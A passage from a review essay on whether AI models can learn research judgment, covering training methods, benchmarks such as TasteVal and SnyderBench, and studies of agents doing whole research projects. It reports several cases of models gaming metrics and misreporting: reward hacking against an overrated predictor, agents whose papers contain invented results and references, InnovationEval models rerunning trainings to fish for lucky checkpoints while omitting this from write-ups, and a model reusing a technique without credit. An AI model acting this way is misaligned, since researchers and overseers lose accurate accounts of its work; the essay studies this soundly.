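Occasional real experiments helped the predictor stay accurate. A predictor that relied only on the first 100 results picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in training. By step 128 this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, because the model in training had drifted towards proposals that the predictor overrated. One of these, a harmful change of optimizer, grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for one family of models. With fresh results, it fell to 8%, and the predictor was still right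 61% of the time at step 128. The drift is another case of reward hacking, but a few dozen well-chosen experiments can correct the predictor.

LM2LM trains a narrow part of experimental taste. It rewards the immediate improvement a proposal should bring, so a control experiment that would explain why the last change worked gets no reward. Wang and colleagues raise the open question of how to balance immediate gains against knowledge that would help with later decisions. Lin and colleagues worked only on pretraining small models, one proposal at a time, and leave complete research projects to future work.

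### Learning from results that are already known

For larger decisions, the delay is a worse problem than the cost. Nobody can train a model by waiting several years, thousands of times over, to see how a research direction turns out. Training on past research avoids the wait because the results are already known.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of published methods from public leaderboards for language tasks. They trained models with 8 billion parameters to predict which method in a pair had scored higher. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right method with the pair presented in both orders, so random guessing gives 25%, and choosing arbitrarily but consistently gives 50%. The best of these models was right on 77.1% of the test pairs,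 and GPT-5 on 61.1%.

The skill carried over unevenly. A version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5% on pairs that another research group had assembled. But on leaderboards outside language processing, such as those for speech synthesis or predicting the properties of molecules, no trained model scored above 49.1%. GPT-5 scored 46.0% there, so the training had helped very little.

The models' reasoning was also sometimes unsound. When Mule and colleagues rewarded correct predictions without first showing the model examples of good reasoning, it stopped reasoning. After they penalized short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before giving its choice. Another version called one idea better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Showing the model examples of reasoning first produced coherent explanations and 71.4% accuracy,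 but the model that gave no reasons was more accurate.

Leaderboards also make the choice easier than it is in real research. They contain only methods that somebody thought worth publishing. Mule and colleagues also left out pairs with close scores, and even the hardest pairs they kept were about one standard deviation apart on the leaderboard. They haven't tested whether the forecasts would help a researcher choose among new ideas.

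Leaderboards measure how well a method meets a goal that someone has already set. Citations come closer to a reward for problem choice, because researchers tend to cite work they find worth building on. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.1 million papers to build 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4. The trained Qwen model did just as well on papers from 2025, published after its training data ended. It also became better at predicting which of two conference submissions had higher review scores.

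In computer science, though, GPT-5.4 led 87.5% to 83.5%. Frontier models may therefore already have much of this skill in the field most relevant to AI research, without training on citation pairs.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller citation judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a model to propose follow-ups to recent papers. The judge compared each idea with the others in its group, and an idea's share of wins became its reward. A jury of three frontier models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea to the original model's 81.5% of the time. Most of that improvement didn't depend on citations, since a model trained using the same judge without its citation training still won 73.0% of the time. Nobody ran any of the ideas, so the result shows only that language models find them more promising.

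Citations have their own problems as a reward. They favor crowded fields and fashionable topics, they can come late to important work, and ideas that nobody pursued have none. Tong and colleagues removed part of the bias by comparing papers within narrow fields and, in some tests, papers by the same author. But a model trained this way still learns what the research community already values. This is a serious limitation for problem choice, because some of the best decisions are to work on something others have neglected.

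### Crediting the right decisions

A long project involves hundreds of decisions, and one score at the end can't show which of them were good. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, addressed this by having a model judge the whole record of the work. They trained an agent called Faraday on Replica, a set of 310 figures from 100 papers. Faraday gets a paper with one figure removed and has an hour on a seventh of one processor to reproduce the figure with its own experiments. That is usually too little computing to repeat the original work, so Faraday has to decide how to shrink the experiment while keeping what it was meant to show.

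No program can check whether the agent did this well, so Claude Opus 4.7 writes a grading rubric for each figure. The criteria cover how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how sensibly the agent used its computing budget, whether it cheated, and how closely the new figure matches the original. A second model, GPT-5.5, then has ten minutes to score the attempt, and it can look through the files, rerun code and see the original figure. It also rates how much each step contributed, and training adjusts the important steps more than the others. Falck and colleagues average three gradings of every attempt to reduce noise.

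Faraday has 27 billion parameters and uses a far larger coding agent to write code, so its training concentrated on directing the work. It was tested on 68 figures from papers that applied AI to other sciences, none of which it had trained on. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks, and its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Automatically improving GPT-5.5's instructions barely narrowed the gap. In one training task, a network failed to learn a timing problem, and the coding agent tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped the agent and found a way to train the network that worked.

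It is less clear that the judge's scores match what good researchers think. Falck and colleagues asked 20 people who had or were working on a PhD to rank attempts chosen because the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed on them, so these were hard cases. Two experts agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs. The rubric judge agreed with an expert on about 60%, but with its own second grading on 83%. So the rubric made the scores consistent without bringing them very close to expert opinion. In 29 of the 41 cases where the judge gave Faraday a clear advantage, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals. That is more than chance, but it isn't evidence about the average task.

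Reproducing a figure takes experimental taste but almost no problem choice, since the paper already supplies the question and a rough method. Falck and colleagues argue that filling in missing details is a first step towards designing original experiments. To test this, they had a model invent 20 variations on the papers, with a different dataset or claim. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, but nobody had checked whether the rubric judge was reliable on invented tasks.

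### Disagreement over what good means

Experts agreed so little about these attempts even though they could all compare them with the original figure. They have less to go on when judging which research idea is worth pursuing. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) accept the disagreement and train a separate reward model on each rater's ratings. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 research ideas.

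Each reward model was best at predicting the ratings of the person or model it was trained on. For the first researcher, the matching reward model put 76.6% of pairs in the right order, and the one trained on the second researcher's ratings put 74.7% in the right order. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings got 54.4% for the first researcher and 45.8% for the second, no better than chance. Some of that gap could come from the inputs, because the reward models trained on language models' ratings were also given a summary of earlier research. Still, the two researchers' tastes were much closer to each other than to Haiku's, which is a reason to be wary of substituting a language model's opinion for a researcher's.

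Gu and colleagues used the rewards to train versions of Qwen3-8B to produce ideas for each researcher. The first researcher preferred the personal model's idea to one from GPT-4.1, by then an old model, in 19 of 30 cases, and the second did so in 17 of 30. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The taste score was also easy to exploit when used alone. In a test with GPT-5.6 Terra as the researcher, a model trained without the separate checks for faithfulness, novelty, feasibility and other qualities lost 69 of 76 comparisons with the full version. A reward based on one person's taste also doesn't measure whether that person is right.

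The simplest alternative is to have a strong model judge what is good. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) call their version RLLM in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 18,774 answers that a still larger model had marked right or wrong. The judge was rewarded for matching those marks, so its own training used an automatic check. They then used its scores to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which did better than when it was trained with either a conventional reward model trained on human preferences or a rule-based checker. The advantage was largest on maths problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare. The method also worked for open-ended chat, where there is no correct answer, but they didn't try it on research.

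RLLM worked best when the judge was much more capable than the model in training and had been trained on that model's own answers. A company training its best model has no better model to use as a judge. This may matter less if the judge has information that the model in training lacks. LM2LM's predictor had real experimental results, and Faraday's judge had the original figure and the finished work. Both trained models ended up better at the task than the models that judged them, although for Faraday the evidence is partly the judge's own assessment.

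Researchers disagree about how accurate a judge has to be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. In one experiment, however, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on problems with complicated mathematical answers, using different checkers. With a checker that agreed with people on 95% of a set of difficult cases, the model's average score over several tests rose from 13.3% to 31.8%. With one that agreed on 83%, the score fell from 13.3% to 9.5%. Random errors at that rate would only have slowed learning, so the model may have found mistakes that it could exploit. Research judgment has no answer key that would reveal such mistakes, and experts often disagree.

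### Whether coding skill carries over to judgment

These methods would matter less if training on code also improved research judgment. None of these studies trained a model on code alone and then measured its judgment, so they offer only indirect evidence.

Some of the evidence suggests that coding skill isn't enough. Before training, Faraday's underlying model could already use the same powerful coding agent, yet it scored worse than every other system Falck and colleagues tested. The agent's coding skill didn't make up for the model's poor direction. But because that skill belonged to a separate model, the result doesn't show whether learning to code improves a model's own judgment, which is what matters for the forecasts.

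Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this judgment depends heavily on experience with experiments. On one set of experiments, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the correlation between its predictions and the real results only from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it past results raised the correlation to 0.89, even at the lowest setting. Among the 13 models compared, the weakest one with past results predicted better than the strongest one without them. Fixing software bugs gives a model little of this experience, though coding tasks that involve training other models would give it some.

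In other results, however, models that are stronger in general also tend to have better judgment. Without past results, the 13 models' correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62. GPT-6 Sol's proposals improved language models on average, while those of the untrained Qwen3.8-27B made them worse. GPT-5.4 predicted citations almost as well as a model trained to do it. Something in how companies make frontier models improves their research judgment, and coding practice could be part of it. But these models also differ in size, training data and the rest of their training, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of coding.

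There is better evidence that judgment carries over from one field to another. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics papers rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Faraday was trained on machine learning papers, and its performance also improved on papers from other sciences. But Mule and colleagues' forecasters did little better than GPT-5 outside language processing.

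A direct test would train a model on code alone and compare its choice of experiments before and after. The same separate agent would write the programs both times, as in TasteVal. If the choices improved, progress in coding would bring research judgment sooner, even if nobody solved the reward problem. If they didn't, judgment would depend on methods like LM2LM and Faraday, which have already improved experimental taste with small models and short experiments. Problem choice would be further behind, since the only rewards anyone has tried for it are citations and opinions.

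## Tests of experiment design and problem choice, apart from coding

Researchers can measure how good models' judgment already is without knowing where it came from. But most research benchmarks score a finished result, which also depends on coding. To test judgment separately, researchers can have somebody other than the model being tested write all the code, as in TasteVal, the benchmark that the multilingual project was written for. They can also ask the model only for an opinion or a written proposal, which requires no code.

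### One coding agent for everyone

TasteVal has eight tasks, which include choosing training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them. They published the multilingual project only because they had left it out of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 is the coding agent in every run, and nobody tells it whether it is working for a person or a model.

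The model under test describes an experiment in words, follows the measurements while the experiment runs, and can cancel it. Afterwards it reads a report and designs the next experiment. It can open the data files, but its computer blocks Python and similar tools, so it can't run experiments itself. It sees its score on one set of held-out examples, while the final score comes from another set that only the coding agent can open. The run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an Nvidia graphics processor, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Thinking between experiments counts only toward the 120-hour limit.

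The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. They had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. This standard is fairly demanding, because a model's average over six runs is compared with the best human run.

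The experts may have had a small disadvantage with the coding agent. In their best runs, the monitoring model rejected an average of 5.6 experiment descriptions, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three quarters of all the experts' rejected descriptions were too vague. But rejections used no computing time, and the experts had far fewer by the end of their runs.

### Taste as computing saved

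Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste as efficiency with computing. A researcher who gets the same result with half the computing has twice the taste. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so they compare them at *s*, the final score of whichever run did worse:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours of computing the expert needs to reach } s}{\text{hours of computing the model needs to reach } s}$$

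If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score that the expert had after 40, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If it ends its 40 hours with a score that the expert had after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. Comparison with the experts works poorly for a model that never matches their first attempt or soon passes their last. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, and convert the results to the same scale.

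| Who designed the experiments | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (experts = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
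| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts, though by an uncertain amount. It refused one of the tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone only changes its multiplier to 2.25. The intervals for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 all include 1, so those models could be slightly worse than the experts. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. These errors tend to affect all the models together, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

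Until December 2025 the leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0. The best-fitting date for the change is 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. When Jaffe and Sherburn varied their statistical method and left out some of the models, the typical estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. But the fast trend so far covers only about three doublings, from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5.

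Using a separate coding agent doesn't seem to hurt the models' results. When Claude Opus 4.8 both designed and coded the experiments, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only designed them, a difference well within the noise. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Opus 5's multiplier rose from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at the highest, so models might do better still if someone spent as much on them as on the experts.

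### Why final scores improve more slowly

The trend in the final scores is much less dramatic. Jaffe and Sherburn put them on a scale where a deliberately poor solution scores 0 and the best expert's result scores 1. On this scale, the leading models' scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

The two measures can differ this much because progress usually slows down during a run. Suppose an expert gets 90% of the way to the final score in 16 hours and needs another 24 hours for the last 10%. A model that stops at 90% has a multiplier of 16/40 = 0.4. A second model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours and ends just above it, so its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. The second model's multiplier is five times as high even though its final score is only slightly more than 10% higher.

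Something like this seems to have happened as models approached the experts' level. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold while the final score roughly tripled. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose another eightfold, but the final score rose by only 63%. The same percentage gain in score now corresponds to a larger compute saving than before, which explains at least part of the apparent acceleration.

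The headline figure therefore describes how quickly models reach results that experts can also reach, which is the relevant quantity for forecasts that treat taste as a multiplier on a company's experimental computing. It doesn't mean the results become twice as good every three months. After the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 is 14% further from the poor solution than the best expert is.

The final scores may have sped up too. The most likely date for a break in their trend is the same day in December 2025, but the evidence for a break is too weak to be convincing (*p* = 0.12). With only eight tasks, a modest acceleration could easily go undetected.

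### Taste or optimization

One could reasonably object that these tasks reward raising a score, which has little to do with taste in the ordinary sense. A model can try one setting after another and keep whatever works. This is easier than in most research because scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise.

Jaffe and Sherburn accept part of the objection. They think the progress has come mainly from tuning settings and adapting known methods, and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas. They had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. The weaker runs mostly used a standard recipe with adjusted settings, and the stronger ones mostly combined published methods. A few of the newer models sometimes changed a method's structure. Neither the submissions nor about 1,600 experiments from the best runs contained a new component.

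The experts did no better by this standard. Of their submissions, 20% used a standard recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed a method's structure, so none had a new component. The absence of inventions therefore can't show that the models lack something the experts displayed. Perhaps 40 hours of work on problems like these doesn't call for invention. The labels are also uncertain, because the research institute Ai2 reports in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* that small changes in the set-up can produce very different verdicts.

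Other evidence suggests that models really are short of new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) covers a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. The study found that the agents' research was rigorous but less novel than people's and still needed human guidance. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, which tests whether models can invent training methods.

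Jaffe and Sherburn's best reply to the objection is an experiment that hid the score. On four of the tasks, they told the models that a score existed but not how it worked, and removed the examples for measuring it. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts used for comparison could still see their scores, so the models would probably look better against people working under the same conditions.

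Easy scoring evidently helps a great deal, although with four tasks even a halving isn't statistically significant. But Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.5 was about as large without the score (9.5 times) as with it (8 times). If Opus 5 had only become better at raising a visible score, its lead should have shrunk without one. Both models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden examples were, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which was often a poor guide. Deciding what to measure is part of experimental taste, and Opus 5 was better at it.

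### Weak points in experimental taste

Claude Opus 5.5 beats the experts on the overall measure, but in the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, models were worse than experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and seldom gave up on an idea halfway. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time. These habits would matter more to a company that spends months on a training run than they do in TasteVal's scoring.

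Models are also improving only slowly at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and asked them to predict each score. The best models' errors are about halfway between those from simply guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the smallest errors that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of that gap by October 2030. Efficiency with computing has risen much faster, so better prediction is probably not the main reason for it.

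A model that gets frequent results doesn't need much foresight, because it can try something, see that it failed and move on. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so it got feedback every hour or two of computing. For many important research decisions, feedback takes much longer.

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make decisions of this kind without running any experiments. They searched records of AI agents working on software and machine learning problems for points where the work could have gone in two directions. Sometimes two attempts at the same task had split there, and one had succeeded. In other cases, a single agent had taken a wrong turn and later corrected it. They showed a model the record up to that point and asked which direction was better. Human reviewers who saw the later results almost always agreed with the answer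 key.

The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right on 59.7% of these 502 questions. An answer counted as right only if the model chose correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing gives 25%. The models averaged 62.3% when the decisive fact was already visible, but 21.0%, no better than guessing, when it emerged only after substantial further work. More reasoning didn't help the two models that Pan and colleagues tried it on.

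This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Sol is also well below the experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.59. Pan and colleagues also made the test harder by removing questions that all of their judging models could answer from the wording alone. The test adds a distinction between decisions with quick feedback and those whose results come late, and TasteVal is good evidence only about decisions with quick feedback.

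In Pan and colleagues' results, coding skill and judgment are related, but a coding score is at best a rough guide to judgment. Across 11 models, the correlation between their test and a well-known software-repair benchmark was 0.63, so coding scores explained about 39% of the variation in judgment scores. The four best coding models were within 4 points of each other on the software benchmark but almost 11 points apart on judgment.

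### Choosing between research proposals

TasteVal does not test problem choice, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. The closest test of it in AI research is TASTE, in which models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

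The researchers' initial scores put two proposals in the same order 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. In 23% of the disagreements, they expected different answers to open questions, such as how widely a technique will work. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

To get usable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of these pairs. This estimate often combines two people's scores, because only 50 of the pairs had another researcher who scored both proposals. Agreement on those 50 pairs was 83%.

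Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the other 18 models did no better than chance. With 92 pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real. But many pairs share a proposal, which makes this evidence weaker than 92 independent pairs would be. Whether Fable 5 has any skill at the task is less clear, because the top score would have been about 60% even if all 19 models had guessed.

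Fable 5's score doesn't seem to be just luck, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning and was 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Together with the overall figure, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. In those pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, against their instructions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points across models. Some of the gap with researchers therefore comes from this preference, which developers could probably fix.

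Claude Opus 5 scored slightly above the experts on TasteVal and near chance on TASTE. This supports the view that models can design experiments well without being able to tell which projects people will value. But TASTE doesn't test problem choice alone, since the researchers scored each proposal's method along with its problem. It also measures agreement with ten people, most of whom will never find out which proposals would have worked.

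Citations offer a measure that doesn't depend on a small panel. TastyBench, from December 2025, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations. It removed the results from each paper and asked a model which of two projects looked more promising. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking.

GPT-5.4 did far better on Tong and colleagues' citation pairs, but that test was easier because the abstracts it showed often mention results. TastyBench hid the results and compared papers on one narrow topic. That is closer to choosing a project before anyone has done it, but TastyBench tested 2025 models on only 38 papers, so it is weak evidence about current models.

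### Better designs for less interesting questions

The best evidence for a split between experiment design and problem choice comes from SnyderBench, a political science benchmark that measures both skills with the same models and graders. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model had to come up with an important question and a convincing way to answer it. Hall and Myers gave the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, as examples.

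AI models and PhD candidates in American politics then compared more than 260 of these proposals with shortened versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach people more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet.

Before 2026, models almost always lost on design. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, a comparison that can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. From January 2026, almost all new models won more often than they lost. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or timing affects one group but not a similar one.

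The models mostly still lost on the value of their research questions. According to a Chinese news report, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model won more than half on the value of its question, and Astra did worse on this than some weaker models. Only Claude Fable 5.1's questions were clearly better than those in Snyder's papers, and with 19 models, one such success could be chance.

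The design results also make it harder to explain the TasteVal results as mere optimization. The political science models had no score to raise and no experiments to run, yet their designs improved at about the same time as efficiency on TasteVal. However, nobody has carried out the proposed studies, so the graders could judge only how convincing they looked on paper.

The comparison with Snyder is probably also easier for models on design than on questions. Many of the papers are decades old, and methods for separating cause from coincidence have improved since then. A model that knows the newer methods can beat an old design without being a better researcher than Snyder was. Questions don't become outdated in the same way, and highly cited papers are likely to have unusually good ones. A fairer test would compare the models with new proposals from current researchers. Hall and Myers say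 they would like to try some of Snyder's unpublished ideas.

A deeper problem with the grades for questions is that the human graders showed no consistent agreement about them. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it, in which case AI has no fixed standard to meet. That can't explain the whole result, because the graders didn't know who had written each proposal, and purely random grades would have put every model near 50%. The models' questions must have been worse in some way that at least some graders noticed.

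### Whether problem choice really lags

AI may still be behind people on problem choice, but there is fairly good evidence that it has caught up on experimental taste in short projects with quick and reliable feedback. On these projects, the best model in TasteVal needs less than half as much computing as a leading expert. It is unknown whether models would do as well on a months-long project with thousands of processors, where their weaknesses with random variation and late evidence would matter more.

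The evidence that problem choice lags is weaker, even though TASTE and SnyderBench both support it. TasteVal scores a model by what happened in real experiments, so a model can beat every expert. TASTE scores a model by whether it agrees with people, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with them. Models can win on SnyderBench, but only by persuading graders who don't agree with each other. Some of the apparent difference between experiment design and problem choice probably comes from how well each can be measured.

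The tests also come from different fields. Researchers who train language models can often see within months whether a direction lowered a model's error, so they may disagree less about which questions are good than political scientists and AI safety researchers do. If so, problem choice would be easier to judge, and perhaps to learn, in that field, which matters most for automating AI research. None of these tests shows whether this is true.

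The TasteVal results complicate the argument that coding comes first. That argument treats research judgment as a single block that AI acquires after coding, but models may already match experts at part of it while companies still rely on people to direct and check the code. Models reached that level on tasks where a program can score the outcome, which fits the premise about checkable work. But less research judgment may therefore be left to automate when a coding trigger fires, and existing tests measure the remaining part worst.

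## Whole research projects and work inside the laboratories

Most tests of experiment design or problem choice measure one skill while somebody else supplies the others. In a whole project, a researcher has to find an approach, build it, notice when it is failing and still have time to try another. If AI coding skill is ahead of research judgment, agents working alone should complete the programming but produce poor research.

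### Two open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so no model could have seen the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the tables of data a model receives no longer resemble the ones it learned from. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question, with $3,000 for model use and more for graphics processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

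The agent did all of the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing processors, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. Kirgis and colleagues only had to set up accounts, extend the deadline, patch one bug in the software around the model and ask for a more readable draft. In a survey before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

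The research was poor, and the two papers scored 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6. The graders found the agent's initial ideas reasonable and much like their own first ideas, but the agent tested them on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked. On the persona question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the detection question, it ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, tried no others although it had more than 100 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that this kind of detector could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

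A separate copy of the model reviewed the agent's drafts in about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. Its reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions, so the agent's failure was in experimental taste rather than problem choice. This is surprising because the same model came close to the best human experts at designing experiments in TasteVal. The most likely reason is that a model in TasteVal sees a score every hour or two, whereas the agent in this study had no score to show whether an approach was promising, and one weak experiment could lead it to abandon a good idea.

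Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also say some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. But a little bias can't explain scores as low as 1 and 2 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw a similar failure, except that this agent used up its whole budget in just over two days.

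### Papers that look better than the experiments

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes *ResearchArena*, in which three agents started with only a field, such as computer vision or operating system design, and also chose the question. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

An automatic reviewer scored each paper from 0 to 10 on the text alone. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and two of the human researchers checked each paper against its files.

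| Agent | Score from the text alone | Score with code and logs | Papers with results that didn't match the files | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

From the text alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as human ones. The same automatic reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to papers that a leading conference had accepted and 5.34 to ones it had rejected. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for such a conference. The main weakness was the experiments, many of which used one small dataset and one model, or left out parts of the agent's own plan. A faster processor didn't solve the problem.

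Inventing results is a separate failing from poor judgment, and the large differences between agents suggest that developers can make it less common. The automatic reviewer is a more general problem because it would have accepted 52% of the human papers that the conference rejected. A model trained to score well with it could learn to write well about weak experiments.

These models date from early 2026, and the agents had little computing power, so the results are better evidence that a convincing paper can hide bad research than of what the newest models can do.

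### Reinventing a training method

*InnovationEval* gave agents a numerical goal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. As Owen describes, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI measured how much of the human technique's improvement each model achieved:

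$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{human technique's score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and at equal training time its share was 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

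Both models claimed more than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, so that chance would sometimes make a useless technique look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both write-ups also included long explanations of mechanisms that had very little effect.

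By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agent started with more exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The results may differ because InnovationEval gave the models a score to raise, whereas the only scores in Kirgis and colleagues' study came from reviewers who kept rejecting the paper.

A lack of ideas can't fully explain the low scores. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out that had probably learned about the technique in training. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt it without acknowledging the source and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore also had trouble turning a known idea into a working experiment, although implementation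 is supposed to be their strength.

InnovationEval has so far tested only one technique. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's best models can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Owen calls recent progress exceptionally fast and thinks models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

### An open problem where AI did better

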